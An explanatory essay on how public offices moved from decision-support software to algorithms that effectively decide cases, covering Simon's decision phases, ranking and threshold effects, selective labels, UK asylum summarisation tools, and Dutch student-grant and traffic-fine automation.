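# The shift from decision-support systems to decision-producing algorithms in public governance

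## What is a decision-support system, and when does an algorithm produce the decision instead?

Public offices decide whether a claimant gets a benefit, an owner may build a house, or a prisoner goes free on parole. Roehl (2023), in *Automated decision-making and good administration*, calls these administrative decisions, meaning legally binding decisions on what is lawful for a specific person or firm in a specific case. The official (the public employee, judge or assessor who formally takes or signs the decision) often has discretion, the lawful freedom to choose between outcomes in an individual case.

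A decision-support system is software that supplies data, models or displays to a person who makes the decision. Computers entered public administration in this role, but over some sixty years many systems came to score cases, rank them, propose outcomes and, in some offices, issue the decision with no official involved. Software is a decision-producing algorithm when the score, rank, filter or category it computes fixes the outcome in most cases unless someone intervenes. "Decision-producing algorithm" is a descriptive label rather than an established term. Researchers more often write of "automated decision-making", which some use so broadly that it covers everything from a helpful screen to a fully automatic refusal.

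A decision-support system and an algorithm that produces the decision can look alike from outside, because an official may sit at a screen and sign off in both cases. Telling them apart requires dividing a decision into parts, and the division the field inherited dates from 1960.

### Simon's phases and the structured decision

Herbert Simon, an American scholar of organisations, split decision-making into three phases in his book *The New Science of Management Decision*. Intelligence is the search for conditions that call for a decision, design is inventing and analysing possible courses of action, and choice is selecting one. In a benefits office, intelligence means noticing that a claim raises an issue the office must settle, design means working out what the office could lawfully do about it, and choice means picking one of those options. The phases nest inside one another, because designing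 an answer can raise a new question of fact. Pomerol and Adam (2008), in *Understanding the Legacy of Herbert Simon to Decision Support Systems*, count a fourth phase in Simon's model, review, which comes after choice.

Simon also placed decisions on a continuum from programmed to nonprogrammed. A decision is programmed to the extent that it is repetitive and the organisation has a definite procedure for it. It is nonprogrammed if the problem is new, if its structure is hard to grasp, or if it is important enough to deserve individual treatment. Experience and better technique gradually make problems more familiar and easier to understand, but not less important. Many decisions by public offices, such as whether to take a child from its parents, are nonprogrammed at least because of their importance.

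Gorry and Morton (1971), two management researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, turned these ideas into a guide for building computer systems in *A Framework for Management Information Systems*. They renamed Simon's two poles "structured" and "unstructured" because they wanted words that described the problem, not the computer. A problem is fully structured if people can write rules for all three phases. Their example is restocking a part whose demand, delivery times and costs are well known.

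An invented example shows why reordering stock needs no person. A warehouse uses 1,200 units a year, placing an order costs $50, and storing one unit for a year costs $3. The standard formula for order size, the economic order quantity, is the square root of (2 × yearly demand × cost per order ÷ yearly storage cost per unit), or √(2 × 1,200 × 50 ÷ 3) = 200 units. If delivery takes half a month, the warehouse will use 50 units while it waits, so it should reorder when stock falls to 50. Detecting that fall is the intelligence phase and calculating the order size is the design phase. The formula gives only one answer, which leaves nothing to decide in the choice phase.

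A semi-structured problem is one in which rules can't handle one or two of the three phases of a decision, which are finding the problem, designing solutions and choosing one. Gorry and Morton thought these problems were the best use for a person working at a terminal. But if a problem was hard to find and easy to solve, they would have the person search for it with the machine's help and "leave the design and choice to the computer". They limited software to fetching data and displaying it well only when all three phases were unstructured.

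They also expected the boundary to move. Well-paid middle managers had once made the reorder decision, and their skill had made a real difference to profits. By 1971 the formula did better than most people, on average and for standard items. They argued that building support systems would speed up this shift, because an analyst must first model how a manager makes a decision and can then see which parts could run without the manager. They saw no threat to managers in this, because ten more problems were waiting for every one solved. That is reasonable reassurance for a firm, but it is less comforting in a benefits office, where a statute may give claimants a right to an official's judgment and they gain nothing from the official having more time for other work.

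The term "decision support" came from the same circle. Morton, who usually published as Scott Morton, had built perhaps the first such system in 1965, for three Westinghouse managers who set the monthly production schedule for washing machines and dryers. He first called such tools management decision systems. In *Reflections of Decision Support Pioneers* (2007), he recalled that two colleagues then started a company of that name, so he switched to a term that also covered people who were not managers. *Decision Support Systems* (Scott Morton, 1979) states the idea most clearly, saying that the aim is to support managers, not replace them, on problems where person and machine together do better than either alone. His example was a chess computer that would look up famous openings, calculate the best move in a simple endgame, and in the difficult middle game raise objections to a move or suggest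 several, while the player still chose. By his account, the chess programs of the day could beat a poor player and give a decent one a limited challenge. Chess programs have long since surpassed the best humans, so the example now illustrates how the boundary between human and machine work moves better than it illustrates their partnership.

Systems called "decision support" have differed in how much they did. Power's *A Brief History of Decision Support Systems* describes a field study of 56 such systems, published by Steven Alter in 1980. Alter sorted them into seven types, ranging from "file drawer" systems, which retrieved items of data, to "suggestion models", which worked through the logic of a fairly structured task and produced a specific decision.

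### Levels of automation

Engineers working on remote control developed a finer scale. It goes back to *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a study of remotely steered undersea vehicles, and the version now common has ten levels. At level 1 the human does everything. At level 2 the computer offers all the options, at level 3 it narrows them to a few, and at level 4 it suggests one. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the human approves, and at level 6 it acts unless the human vetoes the action within a set time. From level 7 upward it acts alone, and the levels differ only in how much the human is told afterwards.

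In a variant of the scale on SKYbrary, an aviation-safety website, at level 3 the system ranks the options by priority, which is closer to the ranked lists that public offices use. The accompanying article, on air traffic control, counts tools at levels 2 to 5 as "decision support". By that usage, a system still counts as support when the human's only role is to approve.

A single number for how automated a system is does not show which part of the work the machine does. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, distinguished four functions that a designer can automate to different degrees: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and carrying the decision out. An expert panel had drawn much the same distinction in the National Research Council's *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998). In a benefits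 office, software might collect wage records with no human help but leave the decision to an official, or a clerk might type in every fact by hand before a formula decides the claim.

Another weakness of the scale for public offices is that it records what a human is permitted to do rather than what they actually do. Two systems can both be rated level 5 even if users reject a third of one system's suggestions and have never rejected any of the other's.

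### One benefit claim, four arrangements

*Understanding Automated Decision-Making in the Public Sector* (Roehl, 2022) distinguishes six ways officials and software can share authority, from minimal automation to autonomous decisions. This section follows a single claim through four such arrangements. In an imaginary sickness benefit scheme, applicants must provide a doctor's certificate and give notice within seven days, but an official may excuse late notice for good reason. A worker applies, having given notice on the twelfth day from a hospital bed.

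In the simplest arrangement, data display, the software gathers the payroll record, the certificate and the date of notice on one screen. The official sees that the notice was late, calls to ask why, considers whether a stay in hospital is a good reason, and grants the benefit. The official carries out all three of Simon's phases, but the search starts from the facts that a designer chose to put on the screen. If the screen has no field for hospital stays, the official must think to ask about them.

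If the office adds a ranked list, a model uses each claim's data to compute a score, which here represents the probability that the claim contains an error, and officials work through the queue from the highest score down. (The engineers' scale covers ranking the options within one decision, but public offices more often rank cases.) The software now does much of the intelligence phase, because the score determines which claims get attention. Officials still handle design and choice for every claim they open.

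When the software proposes a decision, the official opens the worker's claim and finds "refuse: late notice" beside a button marked "approve". There is a human in the loop, meaning that a person must review or approve the computed result before it takes effect. The software has done the intelligence and design phases and left one option. The official still makes the choice and may depart from the result, which is called an override. But it takes one click to approve the proposal, while an override means redoing the design phase by finding out about the hospital, looking up the exception and writing down reasons. Automation bias, the tendency to follow a computed result even against other available evidence, also makes approval more likely.

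In an automatic decision, the software refuses the claim and sends the letter. No official controls any of the three phases. Whoever wrote the seven-day rule into the program made the choice in advance for all late claims, and an official's only role is to review the refusal if the worker objects.

An office can let software decide only the simple cases. Roehl and Crompvoets (2025), in *Inside Algorithmic Bureaucracy*, found this arrangement in Denmark's illness benefits system, which covered about 40,000 decisions a year. If a case called for discretion or lacked essential data, the software passed it to an official with suggested steps, and took it back once the official had carried them out. In three of the four policy areas they studied (illness benefits, farm subsidies and property valuation), software made 70 to 80 percent of the decisions with no official involved, though two of those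 systems were still being introduced. In the fourth area, helping people back to work after long illness, officials handled every case and talked fairly often with the people concerned. Roehl and Crompvoets still describe the authority there as shared, because the software suggested the procedural steps.

One office can therefore use several arrangements at once, so it makes more sense to ask who decides a given class of cases than who decides in the office as a whole. The best-known typology, by Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis, however, classifies whole offices. It calls an office a street-level bureaucracy if officials decide, a screen-level bureaucracy if officials decide but are bound to software, and a system-level bureaucracy if software decides alone.

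### What fixes the outcome in practice

An algorithm produces the decision when its result determines the outcome. An automatic refusal clearly meets this definition, while a data display clearly does not. Cases in between are harder to classify, and an official's signature on the decision doesn't settle them.

The override rate, the share of reviewed cases in which officials depart from the computed result, is a useful but ambiguous measure. If officials approve 970 of 1,000 proposed decisions, the rate is 3 percent, whether they examined every claim and found the proposals sound or approved them without checking. A cleaner test is to change the computed result while keeping the claim the same. If the signed decision changes too, the software is fixing the outcome. It is only supporting officials if they reach the same decision whichever result they see, however often they agree with the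 software. Offices seldom run this test on live cases, so most evidence is less direct. When officials take part because the procedure requires it but rarely change an outcome, their role is procedural involvement.

The distinction also matters legally. If the law requires an office to consider individual circumstances, Roehl notes, the office cannot leave the decision to a system that cannot depart from its guidelines. Lawyers call doing so fettering discretion. In the hospital patient's case, for example, the scheme allows for a good reason, but a program that checks only the date cannot consider one.

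### Written rules and learned models

A system can meet the definition with or without artificial intelligence. In a rule-based system, people translate a statute or policy into explicit conditions, such as "if notice came after day seven, refuse". In a learned model, a training procedure adjusts numerical weights until the model's outputs fit the known results of past cases as closely as it can. The model then computes a score for each new case. In logistic regression, a common and simple form, the software multiplies each fact about the case by its weight, adds the products and a constant to get a total z, and converts z into a probability with the formula 1 ÷ (1 + e^−z). A total of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, and a total of −2 gives about 0.12.

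The office needs a threshold, the score at which the treatment of a case changes, before a probability can determine what happens to anyone. With a threshold of 0.30, a claim at 0.29 proceeds without investigation and a claim at 0.31 goes to an investigator. Whoever sets the threshold is making policy, because the data cannot show how many honest claimants an office should be willing to investigate for each false claim it catches.

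A badly written rule fails in the same way for everyone who meets its condition, and a lawyer who reads the program can find the faulty line. A learned model is wrong about some of the people who resemble the claimant, and the error often can't be traced to a single line, which makes it harder for the office to give the claimant the reasons it owes them.

A system's technique matters less than one might expect in determining who decides. A crude seven-day rule that issues refusals decides more than a sophisticated model that only reorders a queue. Roehl interviewed 43 insiders of Danish public administration, and most of the opportunities and risks they described concerned how far the office had automated the decision rather than any particular technique. Research by the ARC Centre of Excellence for Automated Decision-Making and Society for the ombudsman of New South Wales, Australia, likewise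 attributes the change in government decision-making partly to artificial intelligence and partly to the wider spread of automated systems.

Many systems combine machine learning with written rules. The Danish farm-subsidy system used image recognition, unsupervised machine learning (which finds patterns in data without labelled examples) and a set of written rules. The illness-benefit system ran mainly on written rules, so a search of Danish government for machine learning could easily have missed it, even though it was built to settle most claims without an official.

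## How can a ranking, a filter or a category settle a case before an official sees it?

Many public offices receive more cases than their staff can examine closely, so they need a way to choose which cases get a person's attention and what happens to the rest. Software can do this by ranking cases, filtering them at a threshold, sorting them into categories, or filling in an outcome that stands unless an official changes it. Officials may then have little influence on most outcomes, even if they keep full legal power over every decision.

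### Ranking under limited capacity

An office with a ranked list works down it until staff time runs out. *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off* (Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo, 2025) models this for programmes that look for people in need. The office can examine only a fixed share of the population. It predicts each person's outcome, such as income, and examines everyone whose prediction falls below a cut-off, set so that exactly that share qualifies. The budget therefore fixes the cut-off, regardless of who anyone thinks deserves a closer look. The system's value in this model is the share of people truly in need whom it finds. An office that wants to find the poorest 5 percent but can examine only 1 percent will find at most a fifth of them, even with perfect predictions.

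An invented example shows how much of the result officials control. A benefits office receives 10,000 claims, of which 200 contain serious errors, and it has the staff to inspect 500. A model ranks the claims by probability of error and flags the top 500, and the office pays the other 9,500 unread. The flagged claims contain 100 of the 200 errors, which is a good result, since a random 500 would contain about ten. An official looks at each flagged claim and can reject the flag, which releases the payment without a full inspection. Officials reject 25 of the 500 flags, or 5 percent.

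These officials have seen 5 percent of all claims and changed the treatment of 0.25 percent. The general formula is:

share of outcomes changed by officials = share of cases reviewed × override rate

In the example, that is 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025. Even if officials rejected every flag, they would change only 5 percent of outcomes, because they review only that share of claims. If a manager finds the money to inspect 600 claims, those ranked 501 to 600 move from automatic payment to review by an official. That one budget decision changes the treatment of 100 claims, four times as many as all the overrides combined. The formula counts changes whether or not they were right.

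The official who opens a flagged claim did not choose it and cannot compare it with the 9,500 that nobody opened. The same claim might rank 480th in one batch and 520th in another, so whether anyone inspects it depends partly on what other people have claimed.

An office that wants to find more of the right cases can improve its model or examine more people. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues compare these options using a "prediction-access ratio", the gain from a small increase in capacity divided by the gain from an equal increase in R², the share of the variation in outcomes that the model explains. In their simplified mathematical model, the ratio is at least 1 if the predictions explain between 15 and 85 percent of the variation and the office can examine no more people than are in need. Better prediction matters most when a model explains almost nothing or almost everything. Data on hundreds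 of thousands of German jobseekers showed a similar pattern. An office should expand capacity only if the cost of doing so, divided by the cost of the better model, is lower than the ratio.

They assume that examining someone who turns out not to need help does no harm. That assumption is reasonable for job counselling, but less so for the invented benefits office, where 400 of the 500 flagged claimants made no serious error and most of them must wait for their money.

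### Filters and categories

A filter sends officials only the claims that reach a threshold the office set in advance, so their workload varies with the scores. A threshold of 0.30 might send 900 claims in a bad month to a team that can inspect 500, and someone then has to raise the threshold or let claims wait. An official might have noticed something strange about a claim that scored 0.29, but officials never see that claim. Unless the office records near misses, its staff cannot tell how many cases a slightly lower threshold would have added.

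A filter can also miss many of the cases it should catch while flagging many it should not. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2021 study of a widely used hospital warning system for sepsis, a life-threatening condition. The system missed 67 percent of the patients who had sepsis, although it raised alerts for 18 percent of all patients in hospital. Moving the threshold would have reduced one kind of error but increased the other. Reducing both requires a model that more accurately distinguishes patients with sepsis from those without it.

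Sorting into categories goes further, because the office attaches an action to each group. Suppose an employment office gives jobseekers online advice if their risk score for long-term unemployment is below 0.3, a counsellor if it is between 0.3 and 0.7, and a training place if it is higher. The official sees the label "counsellor" but not the score. Jobseekers at 0.31 and 0.69 therefore look the same on the screen, even though the first is much closer to someone at 0.29, who has a different label. The label also determines the help, so the official no longer chooses it. To get a training place for someone in the middle group, the official has to argue that the classification is wrong, even if the actual reason is that this person would do well on a particular course.

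Categories are much older than predictive models. Liu and colleagues borrow the term "bureaucratic counterfactual" from Johnson and Zhang (2022) for what an office would do without a model, which is often to rank people by hand-written priority categories. Johnson and Zhang studied such categories for housing vouchers and found a loose mixture of aims, including health needs, ties to the local area and traditional ideas about which poor people deserve help. If an office like that stopped using its model, it would go back to ranking applicants by category rather than having an official judge each case individually. Applicants can read the list of categories, but nobody has to state what it is meant to achieve.

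### Defaults

A default is the outcome that takes effect if nobody acts. In the invented benefits office, the default for an unread claim is payment. If the office instead held every claim until an official cleared it, 9,500 people would go without money, even with the same model and staff. The default therefore determines who loses out when the office cannot review every claim. It is not part of the model, so a technical audit of the scores would miss it.

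Defaults also affect cases that officials do open. Suppose, in another invented example, that an official has 420 minutes a day to close 40 files, each with a proposed outcome already filled in. Approving a proposal takes 8 minutes. Changing it takes 33, because the official has to gather evidence and write reasons. Approving all 40 would take 320 minutes, leaving 100 minutes, enough for four overrides at 25 extra minutes each. The official can therefore override at most 10 percent of the proposals, even if a fifth are wrong and the official recognises every one of them. The official sees every file and has the legal power to change any outcome, but the workload limits how often they can use it. An office could weaken the default by requiring written reasons for approvals as well, or by hiding the proposal until the official has recorded a view, but either change would take staff time.

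### Errors that nobody finds

The office in the example unknowingly pays 100 claims with serious errors. Its records look encouraging because one in five flagged claims contained an error, but they include no error rate for the 9,500 claims it paid without reading.

Researchers call this the selective labels problem. A label is the known result of a past case, which a model needs for training. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026), drawing on 2017 work by Lakkaraju and colleagues, explains that people's earlier decisions determine which results anyone observes. The labelled cases are therefore not a random sample, and testing a model on them alone can give a biased picture of it. A literature review in *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) found the problem in child welfare, urban policy, policing,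 credit and financial auditing. For example, *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) notes that on a child-maltreatment hotline, the outcome is observable only if a worker decides to take the call further.

The gap then affects the next model. Suppose that 1,000 of the 10,000 claims come from self-employed people, that 60 of these contain serious errors, and that none reaches the top 500. Their true error rate is 6 percent, three times the average. If the office records every unread claim as correct, its training data will show 1,000 self-employed claims and no errors, and the new model will rank this group even lower. If the office trains only on claims it inspected, the data will contain no self-employed people at all. The model will still score them by extrapolating from other people, but *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert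 consistency* (2018) points out that such extrapolation need not be correct. Conversely, if officials used to inspect a group too often, more of its errors enter the records, and the group looks riskier than it is if the office counts every unread claim as correct.

Statisticians can sometimes correct for the missing results, but a strict cut-off tends to break the assumptions they need. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) gives exact estimates under two conditions. Among cases with the same recorded facts, the choice of which ones to examine must be unrelated to the result, and every kind of case must have some chance of being examined. The first condition often fails when a judge or caseworker picks the cases, because that person may have noticed things the data do not record. The second fails when a ranking picks them, because claims below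 the cut-off have no chance of being examined. Another method uses the results from officials who take up more cases to estimate what the others missed. If every official works from the same ranked list, the differences in how many cases they take up largely disappear.

The simplest remedy is to inspect some low-ranked claims at random, but this takes many inspections when errors are rare. About one in 95 of the 9,500 unread claims contains a serious error, so an office that inspected 50 at random would find half an error on average. It would need to inspect about 1,000 to find ten, which is twice its capacity. It could spread the sample over several years, but it would still be giving up inspections at the top of the list, where errors are easier to find, for information that brings in no money straight away. A manager who is judged on the number of errors found has little reason to do that.

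### Value judgements in the design

Before a model can rank claims by "serious error", someone has to define the term. If the office counts only overpayments, the model will not flag underpayments, and a claimant whom the office has underpaid for years will rank at the bottom of the list. The office could count mistakes by its own staff or leave them out, and it could set the minimum error at $50 or $5,000. These choices change who gets inspected, and the office cannot derive them from statistics.

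The office then needs something it can measure. It has no record of which claims contained errors, only of those in which an inspector reported one, so it uses the inspector's report as a proxy, a recorded stand-in for actual error. *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (Coston and Kawakami, 2022) treats this as a question of validity, the social science term for whether a measure captures what it is supposed to. A model can predict inspectors' reports very accurately and still miss the errors that inspectors habitually overlooked.

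Public offices find it harder than firms do to define a successful result. In *A Framework of High-Stakes Algorithmic Decision-Making for the Public Sector*, Saxena, Badillo-Urquiola and colleagues (2021) argue that this is hard because outcomes such as need or the risk of reoffending are poorly and inconsistently defined, and a person's situation can change several times. They also report a concern that child welfare tools that predict only risk direct attention to what is wrong with a family and away from what might improve the child's life.

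The threshold depends on how the office weighs its two possible mistakes. Let M be the harm from missing an error and F the harm from inspecting a correct claim. If a claim has a probability p of containing an error, the expected harm is p × M if the office leaves it alone and (1 − p) × F if the office inspects it. Inspection is therefore the better choice when p is greater than F ÷ (F + M). If the scores are accurate probabilities, a threshold of 0.30 makes sense only if a missed error is about 2.3 times as bad as a needless inspection, and a threshold of 0.10 only if it is nine times as bad.

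An office that ranks cases under a fixed budget also decides, without noticing, how to weigh missed errors against troubling honest claimants. If the last claim it checks is the 500th on the list, and that claim has a 10 percent chance of error, the office is treating a missed error as nine times as bad as troubling an honest claimant. That ratio comes from the staffing level and will change with the next budget. Liu and colleagues argue on similar grounds that introducing a predictive model is a change of policy and should be evaluated as one. They add that more resources may serve the policy's goals better than a more exact way of rationing them.

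### Language models that summarise the file or draft the decision

Language models, which generate text, enter at a later stage, when the official opens the file but may first read a version of it written by software. The UK Home Office, the ministry that decides asylum claims, uses two tools of this kind. Asylum Case Summarisation condenses the transcript of a claimant's interview, which can exceed 50 pages, and Asylum Policy Search finds and summarises policy information about the claimant's country. Both run on GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, according to *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, an October 2026 report by the Open Rights Group, a digital rights organisation.

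Neither tool scores claims or proposes an outcome, and the Home Office maintains that they cannot replace any part of the decision. Alsherif and Deen (2026) reply in *AI in Asylum Decisions* that both tools shape what caseworkers see by writing text that they read before deciding, and that a human signature at the end does not address this influence. In Simon's terms, the summary tool carries out part of the intelligence phase, because it selects the facts that seem to call for attention.

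The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) describes small pilots from May to December 2024. A tool that summarised transcripts had two eight-week trials. Sixty decision-makers used it in the first and 45 in the second, with 15 in each comparison group, and they logged 334 cases with the tool and 95 without. Users got through transcripts 23 minutes (32 percent) faster on average, which implies about 49 minutes instead of 72. Of the 26 users who answered a survey, 77 percent said the summary helped them understand the case quickly, but only 42 percent thought it gave the right amount of information. Twenty-three percent of users were not fully confident in the summaries. The designers had left out references to the transcript to keep the pilot simple, so anyone who doubted a statement had to search for its source.

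A sample check found decisions of similar quality in both groups. However, specialists had read every summary beforehand and removed the 9 percent that were inaccurate or incomplete, so the pilot only tested how caseworkers decide with summaries that an expert has already approved. None of the users interviewed thought the summary had influenced their decision, but people would find it hard to report how a fact they never saw had affected them.

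The tool went into regular use on 27 April 2026. Home Office specialists sampled 203 live summaries between April and July, according to the Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools*, published in October. At the first assessment, 22 percent failed. Of the 56 summaries that went to a second assessment, 30 failed, or 15 percent of the whole sample. Both rates are higher than the pilot's 9 percent, but the comparison is rough because the standards differ. *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (Illingworth, 2026) quotes the department's marking rule from a freedom of information reply. A summary fails if reviewers judge it useless for getting an overview of the case or give it 2 or less for consistency. Reviewers also score whether it leaves out the most important facts, but a bad score on that alone cannot make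 it fail, whereas missing information was a reason for removal in the pilot.

The Home Office has not disclosed how many summaries the tool produced in those months. The Open Rights Group estimates that the department processed about 70,000 cases, which would mean that specialists checked 0.3 percent. On that estimate, as in the claims example, they could improve at most 0.3 percent of the summaries, even if they corrected every bad one they found. The remaining safeguard is the caseworker, and Illingworth notes that the inbox for reporting errors received seven messages in four months. That could mean that caseworkers noticed few errors or that they seldom reported the ones they noticed.

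How well caseworkers can catch errors depends on whether they still read the transcript. *Asylum*, a minister's written answer to Parliament (Norris, 2026), states that they must read all the evidence before deciding. Alsherif and Deen object that nobody requires them to check the summary against its source. Both can be true, because caseworkers can be required to read both documents without being required to compare them. Illingworth argues that the tool saves time only to the extent that the summary replaces the transcript. That is too strong, because a reader who knows the outline of a story can get through a long record faster, and users in the pilot described the summary as a refresher. But the pilot's time logs cannot distinguish faster reading from skipping.

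Omissions are the hardest errors for a caseworker to notice. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (Kornblith, 2025) tested GPT-4, another older model, on 100 emergency visits. Ten percent of its summaries contained inaccuracies, 42 percent contained invented material and 47 percent left out relevant information, although most errors had little potential for harm. Someone who reads only the summary may notice a statement that makes no sense, but cannot tell what has been left out. The asylum claimant could identify an omission, but the Home Office does not tell claimants that it uses the tool, and they cannot see or correct the summary.

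In October 2026 the UK's borders inspector was considering an investigation of the tools, and the Home Office said it had committed to publishing updated evaluations, according to Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026). The department was also working on an assistant for writing asylum letters, according to an earlier written answer to Parliament, Norris's *Asylum* (2025). If such a tool drafted the decision itself, it would give the official a default decision as well as a selection of facts. An official who disagreed with the draft would need to know the file well enough to write new reasons for a different result.

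## How did public offices pass from computer support to computer decisions?

Officials were approving decisions drafted by computers decades before language models existed. By the early 1980s, Dutch officials who awarded student grants did little except accept or reject the computer's proposals, and after 1986 the computer decided applications without them. Bovens and Zouridis (2002) traced this change, and a more sudden one in the handling of traffic fines, in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*. In both cases, the computers applied written rules rather than learned models.

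### Student grants

Officials at the Dutch State Student Grants Department originally judged whether an applicant was gifted enough and poor enough for a grant, and how large the grant should be. The education ministry saw a grant as more a favour than a right. Most officials knew their students, because the group stayed much the same from year to year, and they sometimes rang a student or a dean to ask how the studies were going. If a shopkeeper's accounts were too badly kept to show the family's income, officials estimated it. They might give a young woman less than a young man because she could sew her own clothes. On occasion the head of the department saw a student arrive by car and concluded that anyone who could afford a car could pay for an education. The main check on these decisions was that a superior had to sign them.

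The department began to mechanise in the mid-1960s. At first its computers stored data about students and printed officials' decisions. As the scheme grew and applications multiplied, the department standardised more of the assessment and the computers took over more of it. By the early 1980s officials were still formally responsible for each application, but in practice they pressed a button to accept the computer's decision. Their involvement seems to have been procedural, although Bovens and Zouridis do not report how often officials rejected a decision.

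The Student Finance Act of 1986 specified in detail how to assess applications. Clerks who typed in students' forms replaced the officials who had awarded grants, and the computer made each decision and printed the letter. A person assessed an application only if the student lodged an objection.

The act also had causes that had little to do with computers. Slaman (2015), in *Staat van de student*, a political history of Dutch student finance, describes how the ministries of education, finance and social affairs fought over it during the budget cuts of 1983 and 1984. The education minister wanted to concentrate help on poorer families, but time ran out, and the ministry of social affairs pushed through a plan modelled on child benefit. Students received a basic grant that varied with age and living situation, those from poorer families could get a supplement, and the travel allowance depended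 on the distance between two postcodes. A computer could process all these facts, but in Slaman's account the ministries were arguing about money and family incomes. Automation came up as a threat to jobs. The offices that paid child benefit feared losing up to half of the 2,200 people who did this work, so they wanted to pay out the new grants themselves.

Around 1996 the grants agency reorganised again. Students were complaining, staff disliked the conveyor-belt work, and the schemes ran on separate computer systems. Students increasingly entered their own data electronically, and the agency drew income data from the tax authorities and personal data from municipalities, so it needed fewer typists too. Student finance is now paid by an agency called DUO. Lokin's inaugural lecture on lawmaking in a digital state, *Digitaal disciplineren anno 2026* (2026), lists DUO among the agencies whose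 systems make decisions in bulk with no human involved.

### Traffic fines

Until 1990, several people could handle a Dutch speeding case, and each could take the circumstances into account. A police officer stopped the car and, depending on the impression the driver made, gave a warning or offered a fine that would avert prosecution. If the driver didn't pay, a public prosecutor reviewed the case and usually proposed a higher sum, but could also lower the fine or drop the matter. A local court was next, and it nearly always imposed a fine. If the driver ignored that too, little usually happened. The police, prosecutors and courts had computerised their records from the late 1970s, but this had little effect on how they judged cases.

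In 1990 the Dutch legislature moved traffic offences from criminal to administrative law, and the government introduced a large information system and a central collection agency, the CJIB. A roadside camera now photographs the number plate, police staff forward the data, and the agency's computer issues the fine. At first the agency did not print its telephone number on the fine. A prosecutor looks at the case only if the driver appeals, and few do. Someone who exceeds the limit by 15 kilometres an hour pays a fixed amount, whatever the reason. Under the old system, a prosecutor could reduce the fine if the driver proved that a traffic sign had been missing, but Bovens and Zouridis wrote in 2002 that the law no longer allowed this.

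Decisions on student grants passed to computers over about twenty years, while decisions on traffic fines did so all at once. Computerised records had left human judgement in speeding cases largely intact for a decade, until a new law removed it.

### Why one automated step leads to another

Bovens and Zouridis argue that when an office automates one step of its work, it has to standardise the steps before it. In the grants department, standardisation began with the decision letter and moved backwards. Printing decisions from a template required a fixed set of outcomes, and assigning cases to those outcomes required categories that every case would fit. The categories determined which facts mattered, so the department could collect those facts on a standard form. Once every application arrived in the same format, a computer could process it from form to letter. Even if a student's car was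 visible from the office window, the process could take it into account only if the form asked about it.

An office can move from printing letters to issuing automatic decisions without anyone proposing to abolish officials' discretion. Dutch ministers and politicians approved the changes to the rules and the spending on computers, but Bovens and Zouridis found that they never openly debated whether the overall change was desirable.

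Some offices can make this shift much more easily than others. A programmer can directly translate a law with an if-then form, such as "if the applicant lives away from home, pay the higher rate". A law that requires officials to weigh a child's safety against the parents' rights is much harder to translate. Large caseloads of similar decisions make a system worth building, and a centralised agency can spread its cost over more cases than many small independent offices could. According to Bovens and Zouridis, the agency also needs a dominant coalition of lawyers and system designers, backed by managers who want efficiency. These conditions tend to strengthen one another, because a new system increases the pressure to centralise the office and write more detailed rules, which makes the next system easier to build.

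This list is plausible, but it rests mainly on two agencies in one country, both of which automated almost completely. To find out which conditions are necessary, researchers would also need to study offices that met them but did not automate. Bovens and Zouridis limited their claim to "decision-making factories", agencies that handle thousands of cases under a legal framework, and excluded teaching, nursing and policing. Peter Hupe, a scholar of public administration, likewise points out that teachers, nurses and environmental inspectors still deal with people face to face.

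### The three types of bureaucracy

The typology compares offices on several features, of which who decides is only one.

| | Street-level | Screen-level | System-level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role of computers | Supportive | Leading | Decisive |
| What computers do | Record data | Assess cases and run a virtual assembly line | Carry out and control the work, and communicate with the public |
| Human part in individual cases | Full | Partial | None |
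| Central staff | Case managers | Production managers | System designers |
| Legal rules | Open, with ample discretion | Detailed, with little discretion | Detailed, with no discretion in carrying them out |
| Boundaries with other organisations | Strict | Strict | Fluid |

The middle type, "screen-level", is a poor guide to who decides the outcome, because it covers both officials who can reject a computer's proposal and typists who cannot. Bovens and Zouridis classify the student grants agency after 1986 as screen-level because clerks still typed in the forms, even though its computer decided without any input from officials. They classify the early fines agency in the same way. In the grants case, software was already making the decisions by 1986, and the later move towards a system-level bureaucracy mainly removed the clerks who typed in the forms.

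### What Bovens and Zouridis thought of the change

Bovens and Zouridis reached a mixed verdict. An office that applies the same program to everyone leaves no room for an official's likes and dislikes, so a grant no longer depends on whether the applicant can sew. They also cite a 2000 study by Marga Groothuis and Jörgen Svensson, which found that the legal quality of decisions rose strongly when expert systems (programs that apply coded legal knowledge) fully supported them. Most errors occurred where the system covered only part of the problem, because officials relied on it too heavily. Bovens and Zouridis suggest in a note that the screen-level office may therefore be constitutionally the worst of the three, which would mean that keeping an official at the screen is not always the cautious choice.

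Their main worry was that discretion had moved from officials to the lawyers, designers and programmers who build the systems. Statutes contain vague terms that somebody has to define before a program can run, and each definition then applies to every case. The designers of the student finance system, for example, built in one reading of the rules on travel expenses, which an administrative court later rejected. Officials who misread a rule affect only the cases they handle, and a superior or a court can correct them. Legislatures had no comparable routine for checking a programmer's reading of a law.

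Bovens and Zouridis were also concerned about unusual cases. They argue that software can be arbitrary by treating people alike when their circumstances differ in ways that ought to matter, whereas officials used to be arbitrary when they treated similar people differently. An unusual applicant may have a fact in their favour that the system cannot record.

One proposed remedy is for parliament to examine how new rules will translate into software before it adopts them. A body such as the national audit office could inspect existing systems. Hardship clauses would let officials depart from an unjust result, panels of users could report recurring problems, and agencies could promise that a staff member would look at a case on request. The proposals also say that agencies should publish their decision trees and checklists online.

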